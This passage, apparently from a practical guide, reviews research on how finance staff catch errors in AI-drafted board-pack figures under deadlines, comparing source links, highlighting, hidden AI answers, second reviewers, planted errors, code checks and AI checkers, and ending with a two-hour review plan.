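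Tracing leaves less room for this kind of compromise. If the ledger shows $50.0m and the draft shows $96.0m, a reviewer won't enter the midpoint, $73m. Compromise is easier with estimates, such as the share of customer debts that a company expects never to collect. If the AI proposes 5% and the evidence supports 2%, a reviewer might settle on 4% and believe she has corrected the error. She might also accept a pessimistic AI estimate because it seems prudent, as the teachers accepted a strict grade, but nobody has tested this with finance staff.

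### When people distrust good AI advice

Other experiments find that experts give AI too little weight. In Commerford, Dennis and colleagues' *Man Versus Machine* (2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted management's estimate of a complex amount. They proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when identical evidence came from a human specialist. The difference was larger when the estimate rested on relatively objective inputs, where an AI might be expected to do well. In experiments described by Gies College of Business, auditors who doubted their own AI skills also discounted sound advice.

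This conflicts with the research on complacency less than it seems to. In these experiments the AI helped to check somebody else's figure, so auditors who distrusted it stayed closer to management's number and risked leaving an error in place. In the board pack the AI produced the figure, so a reviewer who distrusts it will trace more figures than she needs to, which takes longer but lets fewer errors through. The same person could accept an AI's draft and then ignore an AI checker that flags a mistake in it.

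Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists underweight AI predictions, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both may rest on the same features of the image. A finance reviewer makes a similar mistake if she counts the AI's figure and her own estimate as two confirmations when both come from the same sales report. Underweighting the AI does little harm when she can check a figure against a decisive source, such as a bank statement for a loan balance.

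Laboratory experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. Participants often repeat one task for an hour or more, have little to lose from a wrong answer and know the session will end whether or not they concentrate. The slips Fleck and Mitroff identified partly result from such long runs of identical trials. A reviewer who traces 40 varied figures and has to explain any mistake to the chief financial officer has more reason to stay alert.

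Experiments can also make checking look more effective than it is. Researchers have to plant enough errors to measure detection, so the doctors saw wrong advice in half of their cases, and the managers were asked to find errors in documents that contained them. Few experiments last long enough to reproduce two years of board packs in which almost every figure was right. If rare errors are harder to notice in finance, as they are in breast screening, the detection rates of 41% and 63% overstate how often reviewers would catch a single wrong figure in a pack.

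## How deadlines change the way people check

A reviewer who runs short of time can examine fewer figures, rush each check or accept figures on weaker evidence. Most people probably do some of each. A manager can easily count how many figures the reviewer examined, but will find little record of rushed checks or lower standards.

### When two hours become one

Suppose the chief financial officer brings the board pack's deadline forward, so the reviewer has one hour instead of two. As before, 6 of the 120 figures are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly through the pack. The reviewer takes 3 minutes to trace a figure and recognises half of the errors she examines.

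If she still spends 3 minutes on each figure, she traces 20 figures instead of 40. Those 20 contain one wrong figure on average, and she has a 50% chance of recognising it, so an average of 5.5 errors go undetected instead of 5.

She could instead trace all 40 at 90 seconds each. In Lijo's model of checking, each further minute finds the same share of the errors that she hasn't yet noticed. If 3 minutes gives her a 50% chance of noticing an error, 90 seconds gives her:

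1 − 0.5^(1.5/3) = 29%

On that assumption, which leaves out the time she needs to find the source, rushing 40 checks is slightly better than doing 20 properly. If opening the right document takes a minute, a 90-second check leaves her 30 seconds to read it, compared with two minutes in a proper check, and her detection rate falls to 16%.

| Review | Figures traced | Detection rate | Errors found | Errors that escape |
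|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, 3 minutes each | 40 | 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| One hour, 3 minutes each | 20 | 50% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| One hour, 90 seconds each, sources open at once | 40 | 29% | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| One hour, 90 seconds each, a minute to open each source | 40 | 16% | 0.3 | 5.7 |

When opening a source takes about 26 seconds, a reviewer with an hour does equally well by checking more figures quickly or tracing fewer properly. She can speed up if every figure links to its source page, but she should trace fewer figures properly if she has to search shared folders for the bank statement.

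Lijo also weighs the lost hour using what he calls the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors that escape. Tracing 20 figures instead of 40 saves 60 minutes and lets through half an error more, so the shorter review saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than 120 minutes to fix. In the earlier ranking example, an error in the headline margin took 600 minutes to fix.

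Accepting weaker evidence is harder to measure. Suppose the draft gives interest cost as $880,000 and the ledger shows $850,000. With two hours left, a reviewer would ask the preparer about the difference. With five minutes left, she assumes it is a late adjustment and ticks the figure. A record of her work would look normal because she opened the right document and read it for the usual time, but she has let an error through.

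### AI advice against the clock

Most experiments on time pressure and AI advice don't separate rushing from accepting weaker evidence, since participants have less time for each answer and may also be readier to accept the AI's. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave 316 people logic puzzles in which they had to choose the best medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

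Some participants saw the AI's recommendation first. Others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation, and a third group had no AI. Everyone worked for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly gave some people in each group a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though they could go over the limit. The best medicine scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5.

| Group | Average score, without and with the clock | Seconds per puzzle, without and with | Flawed advice followed, without and with |
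|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
| No AI | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |

Among people who saw the AI's answer first, the time limit raised the rate of following flawed answers from 41% to 59%. Their average score hardly fell, because the AI was usually right and following it saved time. They also scored far higher under the time limit than people without AI. But a reviewer's job is to find the AI's errors, so the increase in following flawed answers matters more to her than the average score.

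Time pressure also changed which kind of help worked best. Without it, it made little difference whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were 14 seconds faster and about equally accurate, so Swaroop and colleagues judge that order the better trade-off in those conditions. For someone checking a board pack, answering first looks safer, since people who did so followed less of the AI's flawed advice.

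In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Those who saw the AI's answer first followed flawed advice 56% of the time with the clock and 51% without it, not a significant difference. The gap may have been small because people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it disappeared. If finance staff do the same, a rushed quarter-end could affect how they check figures in a quiet month.

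The participants were crowdworkers solving puzzles with all the information on one screen, and 40% of the AI's recommendations were flawed, a far higher error rate than in most board packs. The next experiment tested experts on a task from their own work.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this without AI, then repeated the task two weeks later when they could see an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

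In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had first answered correctly without it gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The rate would be higher as a share of only the estimates that experts had first got right. In another 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a wrong answer. Overall, the AI reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

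These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each case. Their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it), but the errors varied so widely within each set of 19 that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The stronger evidence comes from all the estimates together. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its estimate). An expert who first said 20%, saw 40% from the AI and settled on 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which reports on the same experiment, found that confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. A rushed reviewer may therefore not notice that she is relying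 more on the AI.

A follow-up, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, March 2026), analyses the same 28 experts again, so it is not independent confirmation. It estimates how much weight the experts gave to the AI and to their own earlier estimates in their final answers. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on their own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

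The shift is modest. Suppose a reviewer would estimate without the AI that customers will fail to pay 2% of what they owe, and the AI proposes 5%. If she weighted the two estimates as the pathologists did, she would settle on roughly 3.2% without a deadline and 3.4% with one. On receivables of $38.6m, the deadline would add about $80,000 to the error if her own estimate was right.

### When less time reduces reliance

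Some experiments have found that time pressure makes people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which people first decided alone and then saw the AI's recommendation. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to reconsider.

The order in which people see answers may explain the difference. Moving away from an answer takes effort, so people in a hurry may stay close to the first one they see. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises an experiment that fits this explanation. Participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were more likely to adjust far enough from a wrong one. In a board pack, the AI's figure normally comes first, so a deadline is likely to keep the reviewer closer to it.

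### Time limits, penalties and spare time

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a time limit with the threat of losing money. They asked 302 crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. Each judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. A correct answer earned a $0.50 bonus. For some reviews a wrong answer cost $0.80, and for others participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

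According to the paper, pressure can improve or worsen people's use of advice, but the improvement came from the penalty, a threat of losing money. The threat made people better at accepting correct advice when the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, but worse at it when a chatbot wrote the explanation. People facing the penalty took 40% longer over their first answer, yet their overall accuracy hardly changed.

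The time limit mostly did harm. Accuracy fell slightly and was associated with the type of pressure in the researchers' statistical model. The averages also suggest that people became worse at telling good advice from bad, although the model showed no clear effect of pressure on this ability. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision".

Participants took 20 seconds on average with a 30-second limit and about 30 seconds with no limit, so they rushed more than they needed to. A reviewer may do the same if she watches the clock instead of working out how many minutes she has for each figure. In other respects, the task is a poor match for tracing figures to their source, because people can identify fake reviews only 55% of the time and participants had no source to check the reviews against.

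In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay about a town's polluted water, based on seven documents. Some had a chatbot for only the first third of the time, some for only the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot for the first third scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.5 for those who had it throughout and 2.75 for those who had none.

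With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began on their own, but helped those who began with the chatbot much less. Writing an essay is different from checking figures, but the result suggests that a reviewer who starts by reading the AI's commentary might gain less from an hour's extension than one who starts with the ledger.

None of these experiments timed finance staff checking an AI's figures, and perhaps no published experiment has. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) is closer in subject. Its AI agents typically finished audit workpapers in 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors estimated that the same tasks would take 2 to 12 hours by hand. But those estimates leave out senior review and correcting errors, and nobody timed people checking the agents' work.

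The claim that deadlines make finance reviewers accept more of an AI's errors is therefore an inference from studies of puzzles, tissue images and hotel reviews. It is most convincing for estimates and commentary, where reviewers have to use their judgment, as the pathologists did. A bank statement shows whether a loan balance is right, so for those figures a deadline probably does harm mainly by keeping reviewers from opening the statement.

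### What auditors cut first

Research on auditors is closer to finance work, although it doesn't involve AI. Auditors work to filing deadlines and to time budgets, which set the hours for each job. The auditors in Mocadlo's experiment reported extreme deadline pressure on an average of 59% of their engagements. Mocadlo points out that missing a deadline is certain to have consequences, while reduced effort is rarely discovered.

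When the pressure is unexpected, auditors can work faster, stay later, bring in colleagues or sign off prematurely, marking a step as complete before they have finished it. How often this happens is hard to measure because auditors have good reasons not to admit to signing off early.

Longer hours protect the work, at least until people are tired, but they cause another problem if staff don't record them. Suppose a reviewer has a budget of two hours to check the board pack but needs three. If she writes two on her timesheet, her manager will think two hours is enough and set the same budget next quarter.

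How auditors skip work depends partly on their instructions. Mocadlo describes an experiment by McDaniel (1988) in which some auditors followed a detailed list of steps and others had a looser plan. Under time pressure, those with the list dropped some steps and completed the rest, while those with the looser plan were more likely to do part of every step and finish none. A manager can spot and reassign a dropped step more easily than a partly finished one.

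Auditors also tend to save time on tasks that need judgment. A test of sales records has clear steps, so a skipped one is obvious, but an auditor can base an expected value on a rough total and still call the task done. Mocadlo's result, described earlier, fits this pattern. When time was short, auditors who started with the sales records formed worse expected values, but their search for errors did not suffer. Across all 113 auditors, including those who started with the expected value, the difference between the two tasks was not significant.

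Telling auditors that an account was risky didn't make them start with it or check it better. This is weak evidence, though, because only about half of them correctly remembered the risk levels afterwards. The order of the tasks in the instructions had a clearer effect. When the sales records came first, 43 of 56 auditors started with them, compared with 24 of 57 when they came second.

Other experiments that Mocadlo reviews had broadly similar results. Bowrin and King (2010) found that less time reduced auditors' performance on a complex task but not on a simple one. In a study by Coram and colleagues (2004), auditors under budget pressure cut their samples short when the risk was low, which is a sensible way to save time. But they were as likely to accept a doubtful explanation from the client when the risk was high as when it was low.

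This suggests that a rushed reviewer of the board pack will still compare the loan balance with the bank statement. But she is more likely to accept "driven by new customers" without checking it, or to write down "last year plus 4%" as her expected revenue without asking whether anything has changed.

### Busy seasons and shorter filing periods

Many companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors are busiest at the same time. Mocadlo cites López and Peters (2012), who found larger abnormal accruals at companies audited in the busy season, particularly when the local audit office had more clients or larger ones. Accruals are the part of profit that depends on accounting estimates and timing, and abnormal accruals are the portion that a statistical model can't explain by the company's business. They can be a sign of misstatement, but they aren't a measure of how many errors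 the accounts contain.

Glover and colleagues (2015) found lower audit quality at companies that filed at or near their deadline, but the deadline may not be the cause. A company with disorganised records or a dispute over an estimate will probably file late, and its accounts would be more likely to contain errors even if the auditors had another month.

A rule change gives a fairer test because companies don't choose when it happens. In 2003 the SEC gave larger companies less time to file their annual reports. Bryant-Kutcher and colleagues (2013) found that these companies became more likely to restate their accounts, especially those with December year-ends. Lambert and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of the companies' reported earnings fell. Restatements are better evidence than accruals because a restatement means someone found an error in the published accounts.

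But the rule also gave the companies' own staff less time to prepare the figures, so some of the extra errors may have been in the accounts before the auditors saw them. The studies can't easily separate those from errors that rushed auditors missed. Similarly, if a late subsidiary delays the draft of a board pack, the preparer has less time to trace the AI's figures and the reviewer has less time to catch what the preparer missed.

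### Whether a tighter deadline can help

In these experiments, people did some tasks faster under time pressure with little loss in performance. Mocadlo's auditors did as well on the sales records with ten minutes less for the two tasks. In the puzzle experiment, people who saw the AI's answer first nearly halved their time under pressure and scored 0.03 lower. These results are the closest support here for the common belief that deadlines improve concentration, but they show only that people had some time to spare, not that the pressure made them notice more. In both experiments, a less visible part of the work also suffered.

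Advance warning of a deadline seems to help more than the pressure does. Mocadlo cites Low and Tan (2011), who found that auditors tended to do better when they knew beforehand that time would be short, especially if they also had instructions to develop alternative procedures. If the reviewer of the board pack learns on Monday that she will have one hour on Thursday, she can choose her 20 figures and open the sources in advance. If she instead learns halfway through a two-hour check that she has only one hour, she has already used it on whichever 20 figures came first.

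## Ways to make a review catch more errors

Most ways to improve a review either make each check quicker or make the reviewer more likely to recognise an error when she reaches it. Some improve one but make the other worse.

### Links from each figure to its source

A source link connects a figure in the draft to the line it came from in a ledger, contract or filing. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each figure, and one of those minutes goes to finding the document, a working link cuts the check to two minutes. In two hours she can then trace 60 of the board pack's 120 figures instead of 40. If six figures are wrong and she catches half of the wrong ones she checks, she misses 4.5 errors on average instead of 5.

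Links can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI models mark the key facts in a question and colour the matching parts of their answers. People checking the answers under time pressure took 47 seconds per answer with the colours, compared with 62 without, and were better at recognising correct ones. But the colours also tended to make people believe wrong answers. The questions were mostly puzzles, arithmetic and reading exercises, and the marked facts were in the question itself, so this is indirect evidence about filings and ledgers. The risk matters more to a reviewer than to most users, because nearly all of the AI's figures are right and her job is to find the wrong ones.

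If a figure was taken from the wrong column, its source link will still lead to a matching number, so the reviewer should read the heading, date and unit before comparing the numbers. This is easier when the link opens the row with its column headings visible than when it opens a 90-page PDF.

FinVerify, the checking system built by Guan and colleagues, uses a simple program to discard any quotation that doesn't appear in the source or doesn't contain the number it is supposed to support. This catches invented citations, but a genuine quotation can still give a number for the wrong period or in the wrong unit.

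### Highlighting doubtful passages

In a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture, 140 of the firm's research staff used ChatGPT drafts to write two company profiles. Orange marked statements in the drafts that might be untrue, blue marked requested information that was missing, and purple marked text that matched the request and known sources. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) summarises the experiment for Accenture, and *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice* (McLaughlin) reprints the researchers' article.

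| Highlighting | Omissions found | Extra time on the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% and 61% |

People without highlighting also missed 31% more errors than the others in the first task and 10% more in the second.

Chakraborty reports that the strongest highlighting improved detection but took longer. The omission figures suggest that its extra purple marking, for text that looked right, only added time, since people who saw just the likely errors and omissions found at least as many omissions. The extra marking may just give people more to read. The large gain on omissions is the most useful result for finance, because a reviewer who traces only the figures in a draft can't find a loan that the AI left out.

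A working tool would probably do worse, because people as well as software prepared the study's highlights. The researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose, but they don't report in their article how many participants caught those. A finance team would need that number, since no tool will mark every error. Suppose software highlights 12 of the pack's 120 figures, including three of the six errors. The reviewer can trace all 12 in 36 minutes, but if she then treats the other 108 as checked, she will miss the remaining three errors.

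*SpanUQ* (2026), which scores how uncertain an AI is about each part of its answer, warns against treating unmarked text as safe. Scores based on asking the AI several times also make an error look safe if the AI repeats it every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can state falsehoods with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Highlighting based on an outside comparison, such as a list of figures that differ from the ledger, doesn't have this weakness.

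The highlights didn't make people feel more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Renée Gosline, an MIT researcher on the study, who suspects overconfidence. A team therefore has to count the errors its reviewers catch to decide whether highlighting works, because it can't rely on their own impressions.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

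Auditors who estimated gross profit before seeing the reported figure were misled less often than those who saw it first. The same was true of people who answered the timed puzzles before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first added 14 seconds per puzzle. The same delay on each of 40 figures would add about nine minutes, leaving time to trace three fewer figures.

Hiding the draft's values can also help when a reviewer traces figures to the ledger. She usually reads $96.0m in the draft and looks for $96.0m in the ledger, so if the AI took the figure from the wrong column, she ends up in that column too. Instead, the preparer can send a list of labels without values, such as "revenue, second quarter, $ million". The reviewer finds each figure and types it in, and a spreadsheet formula compares it with the draft. She has to decide for herself which column holds the second quarter, so an AI's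 misreading of the label would no longer affect where she looks.

This fails if she has already seen the numbers in the covering email. It also doesn't help if the label is wrong, such as "debt" where the directors need net debt. For estimates, a reviewer can satisfy the rule with a careless guess, as some of the rushed auditors in Mocadlo's experiment did.

Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers is probably better than warning them about it. Lijo cites research in which AI systems reviewing computer code missed faults when given a misleading description. Removing the description let them detect the faults again. In related work, AI judges stayed close to an earlier score even when told to disregard it. Instructions have also failed to remove anchoring in people.

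### A second reviewer

Two reviewers with two hours each can trace 80 different figures or the same 40 twice. With six errors in the pack and a 50% detection rate, the first plan finds two errors on average. The second finds 1.5 if the reviewers' misses are independent, and only one if they always miss the same errors. In general, a second look at a figure finds an error with probability:

(1 − detection rate) × detection rate

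If a second look at a figure is 50% as likely to catch an error as a first look at an unchecked one, it is worth the time only when the expected cost of an error in that figure is at least twice that of the unchecked one. A debt ratio close to a loan agreement's limit would qualify, but most figures in the pack wouldn't.

Reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If the students' misses had been independent, groups of three would have found about 95%.

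Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other one is there. If both reviewers' detection rates fall from 50% to 30%, together they find 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the errors. One careful reviewer would find about as many in half the working time. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer does not reliably prevent over-trust in the AI.

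The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's tick marks and should use a different method. One can trace figures from the draft to the sources, while the other starts with the bank's list of loans and looks for each loan in the draft. They should also agree in writing who will check which figures, because two people can both look at a figure without either checking it against the ledger.

### Recomputing with fixed code

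A script or locked spreadsheet can take revenue and cost of sales from the ledger, calculate the margin and compare it with the figure in the draft. It applies the same rule every month, without errors from fatigue. Writing and testing the rules may take days, but each later run takes seconds.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) shows that the errors an automated check catches depend heavily on which rules the team writes. Panda changed one number at a time in the annual figures of 43 large US companies, producing 1,942 sets of statements with an error. A program that tested 15 accounting relationships caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets. It caught every mismatch between statements, such as closing cash that differed between the cash-flow statement and the balance sheet, but only 31% of the errors in totals and subtotals and 14% of those in comparisons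 between years.

The size of an error made little difference. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the program caught any error that broke one of its rules and missed all the others, however large. When Panda raised the tolerance to 5%, the share of errors the program caught fell to 21.5%.

With rules added to cover 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. For example, the data included capital spending but not acquisitions, so a rule that capital spending should equal investing cash flow failed on correct accounts. A finance team has its whole ledger, so it can write rules that hold exactly for its own accounts.

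The code has to read directly from the ledger. If it reads a table that the AI extracted, any errors in that table will carry through to the results, even if the code's arithmetic is correct. Someone should also test the code on past packs with known answers, particularly if an AI wrote it, because it may contain the same misunderstanding as the draft.

### Planting errors to measure the detection rate

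None of these measures tells a team what share of errors its reviewers catch. Seeded errors can. Suppose a manager plants ten errors in a copy of a board pack and the reviewer checks every figure. She finds seven of the ten, along with four real errors. If she is equally good at finding both kinds, her detection rate is about 70%, and:

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.7

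About 1.7 real errors remain, in round numbers two. The three planted errors that she missed are also still in the copy.

The estimate is rough because finding seven of ten planted errors is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. If the reviewer found four real errors, the total could be anywhere from 4.3 to 11.5, so there may be none left or as many as seven. If the team repeats the exercise with ten packs and reviewers find 70 of 100 planted errors, the range for the detection rate narrows to 60% to 79%. The formula is useless when the reviewer finds no real errors, because it then gives a total of zero whatever her detection rate.

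In a partial check, the share of planted errors a reviewer finds depends on how many figures she examines as well as how many errors she recognises. If she traces only 40 of 120 figures and the errors are spread at random, she will never check most of the figures that contain them.

### When planted errors are too easy

If the reviewer finds 70% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the four real errors she found imply eight in total, so four remain instead of two. There is good evidence that planted errors can be easier to find. In Panda's statements, changing a figure by a percentage sometimes left odd decimals, so that $532m became $534.66m in a table of whole millions. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors in a test set with the decimals left in, but 79% when Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of the table.

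Lijo's AI reviewers caught 89% of the planted figures that belonged to another company in the same brief, an error that made the same number appear twice in the draft. They caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error, such as transposed digits or figures from an earlier period.

A planted error in revenue can be easier to catch than a real one if it breaks a total, because a real error has often carried through to every total before the reviewer sees it. Reviewers may also look harder if they know errors have been planted. The best errors to plant are therefore the team's own past mistakes, with the same rounding, the same mix of types, and every affected figure changed to match. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not which pack is the test.

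The safest way to remove planted errors is never to put them in the version that will go out:

1. The manager saves the original and plants the errors in a separate copy.
2. Someone other than the reviewer keeps a list with each location, the original value and the planted one.
3. The reviewer works on the copy, and the preparer transfers only her real corrections to the original.
4. Before release, a file comparison between the first original and the final version should show those corrections and nothing else.

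Sending the directors the corrected copy would be a mistake, because it would still contain the three errors the reviewer missed. She also spends minutes on errors that never mattered instead of on the actual review, so a quiet week is a better time for the exercise than a two-hour deadline.

### False threats in airport screening

Airport security has used planted errors for years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A message afterwards shows the screener whether she caught it, and supervisors can calculate her detection rate. Screeners also see threats more often, which should help, since people in the tool-search experiment missed more tools when tools were rare.

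In later experiments, published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and feedback after every answer helped people keep finding targets even after targets became rare again. The practice mainly made people readier to answer "yes", which can also lead to more false alarms.

A finance team could copy this by giving reviewers a short exercise with planted errors before quarter-end. But a screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, while a reviewer may see one reporting pack a quarter, so it will take years to measure the reviewer's detection rate. The airport software also removes the images it plants, whereas someone has to take a false revenue figure out of a document. In both settings, a good score on planted examples may be a poor guide to how well someone catches errors that look different.

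### AI as a checker

The quickest extra reviewer is another AI model. Panda gave 14 models a sample of the same statements, 43 unaltered and 62 with one error each, and asked them whether the numbers were consistent.

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
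| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed code with 15 rules | 52% | 0% |

A checker that flags everything is useless, even though it catches every error. The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, compared this with total current assets of $35.0 billion and reported an error. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified statement didn't list. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the difference was real but had a similar innocent explanation.

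The instructions are partly to blame, because Panda's checklist gave simplified formulas for subtotals and may have encouraged the models to treat every gap as an error. The table covers one run per model with one set of instructions, and it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Only Claude Sonnet 4 did well enough to suggest that AI checking is possible, and its score falls from 100% to 79% without the odd decimals. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 flagged every correct statement. A team should test the exact model and instructions it plans to use, on correct packs as well as ones with errors.

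FinVerify divides the work between a language model and fixed code. Guan and colleagues designed its checks around their classification of agents' errors, and it works in four steps:

1. The language model identifies the measure in question and each input, with a quotation, period, unit and company.
2. A program discards quotations that it can't find in the source.
3. Fixed rules decide which checks apply, such as whether two inputs cover the same period.
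4. The program rejects an answer if it can show a violation and accepts it only if every applicable check passes. It leaves anything else undecided, for a person to look at.

The researchers compared this with an AI judge that simply read the evidence and gave a verdict. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5. The percentages below are shares of the numerical answers.

| Test | FinVerify: wrong answers rejected | FinVerify: right answers rejected | AI judge: wrong answers rejected | AI judge: right answers rejected |
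|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtotals in company filings | 98% | 3% | 96% | 49% |
| Multi-step analyses by agents | 71% | 39% | 36% | 7% |
| Questions about filings | 50% | 13% | 55% | 49% |
| Questions on a passage and table, FinQA | 27% | 10% | 72% | 69% |
| Questions on a passage and table, TAT-QA | 7% | 2% | 72% | 62% |

In the first three tests, FinVerify could also look up the underlying SEC filings or tables from them, but the judge couldn't. In the last two, it had only the passage and table the drafter had used, and it rejected few of the wrong answers. This suggests that access to another source matters more than the elaborate method, although the tests also differ in difficulty. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that giving the judge the same filings would make the comparison fairer. They also derived their error categories from the same agent analyses they used as a test.

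At the rates for subtotals, FinVerify would flag about ten figures in a board pack with six errors, and nearly six of those flags would be right. Tracing all ten would take half an hour. The judge would catch almost as many errors but flag 62 figures, which would take over three hours to trace. At its rates for multi-step analyses, FinVerify would reject about 49 figures and leave another 24 undecided, far more than the reviewer can trace in two hours.

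A checker can repeat the drafter's mistake. An AI put Texas Instruments' total current assets at $8,946m because it left out $4,804m of inventory. FinVerify's language model read the same excerpt and made the same omission, so the answer passed the checks on source, period, comparability and arithmetic. FinVerify rejected the answer only because it also read the calculation the company had filed with the SEC, which includes inventory and gives $13,750m.

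A second AI that reads the drafter's table can agree with it and still add almost nothing to the review. The checker should compare the figures with an outside source. For a board pack, that is the ledger or bank statement, because management accounts aren't filed with the SEC. The checker should also not see the drafter's explanation or confidence score.

An AI check adds expense and time even when there are no errors to find. In one of Lijo's tests, a small model drafted briefs and a larger one reviewed them. The two-step process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the larger model write the briefs itself. Neither version contained errors.

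### A two-hour plan for the board pack

This plan is for one reviewer with no source links, no checking code and three minutes for each figure she traces.

| Minutes | What the reviewer does | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Estimates two headline figures from outside records before opening the draft | 2 figures | Errors smaller than the tolerance |
| 10–45 | Runs the other magnitude tests on units, totals, links, trends and ratios | All 120 figures, though some only for unit and sign | Wrong definitions, consistent mistakes and many figures in prose |
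| 45–90 | Traces the 15 figures that rank highest by the expected saving per minute, with the AI's values hidden | 15 figures | Errors that she doesn't recognise |
| 90–105 | Traces 5 figures drawn at random from the other 105 | 5 figures | Nearly everything else in the pack |
| 105–120 | Follows up errors and reruns the totals after corrections | Up to 5 related figures | Wider damage from a shared cause |

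She runs the magnitude tests before the tracing because they can change the ranking. If a subtotal is out by 9.0, she moves its parts to the top of her list. She can learn almost nothing about this pack from the five random figures, but if she checks five in each of ten packs and finds no errors, she can estimate that the error rate of the low-ranked figures is below about 6%, as long as the AI and the task stay the same.

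Under this plan, she traces 20 figures instead of 40. If the six errors are spread evenly and she recognises half of those she examines, she catches half an error fewer on average by tracing, so she has to find more than that in the other hour. If the magnitude tests find two of the six, she misses about 3.7 errors on average, compared with 5 when she spends both hours tracing.

Links or checking code would improve the plan. If a program tests the totals and the links between statements before she starts, she saves about 15 minutes and can trace five more figures. A second reviewer should take 20 or more different figures, starting with the next one in the ranking.

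The last 15 minutes are the weakest part because they may be too short to follow up an error. If a revenue figure is wrong and 12 untraced figures depend on it, tracing them would take 36 minutes, so she would have to ask for a later deadline or send the pack back. If she finds no errors, she can use the time to trace five more figures from the ranking, which still leaves 95 of the 120 untraced, including most of the commentary. A claim that new customers drove the growth, or a revenue figure that doesn't deduct $8.0m of rebates, could pass every step unless she opens the customer records or the contract.

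## Signing off and recording what was checked

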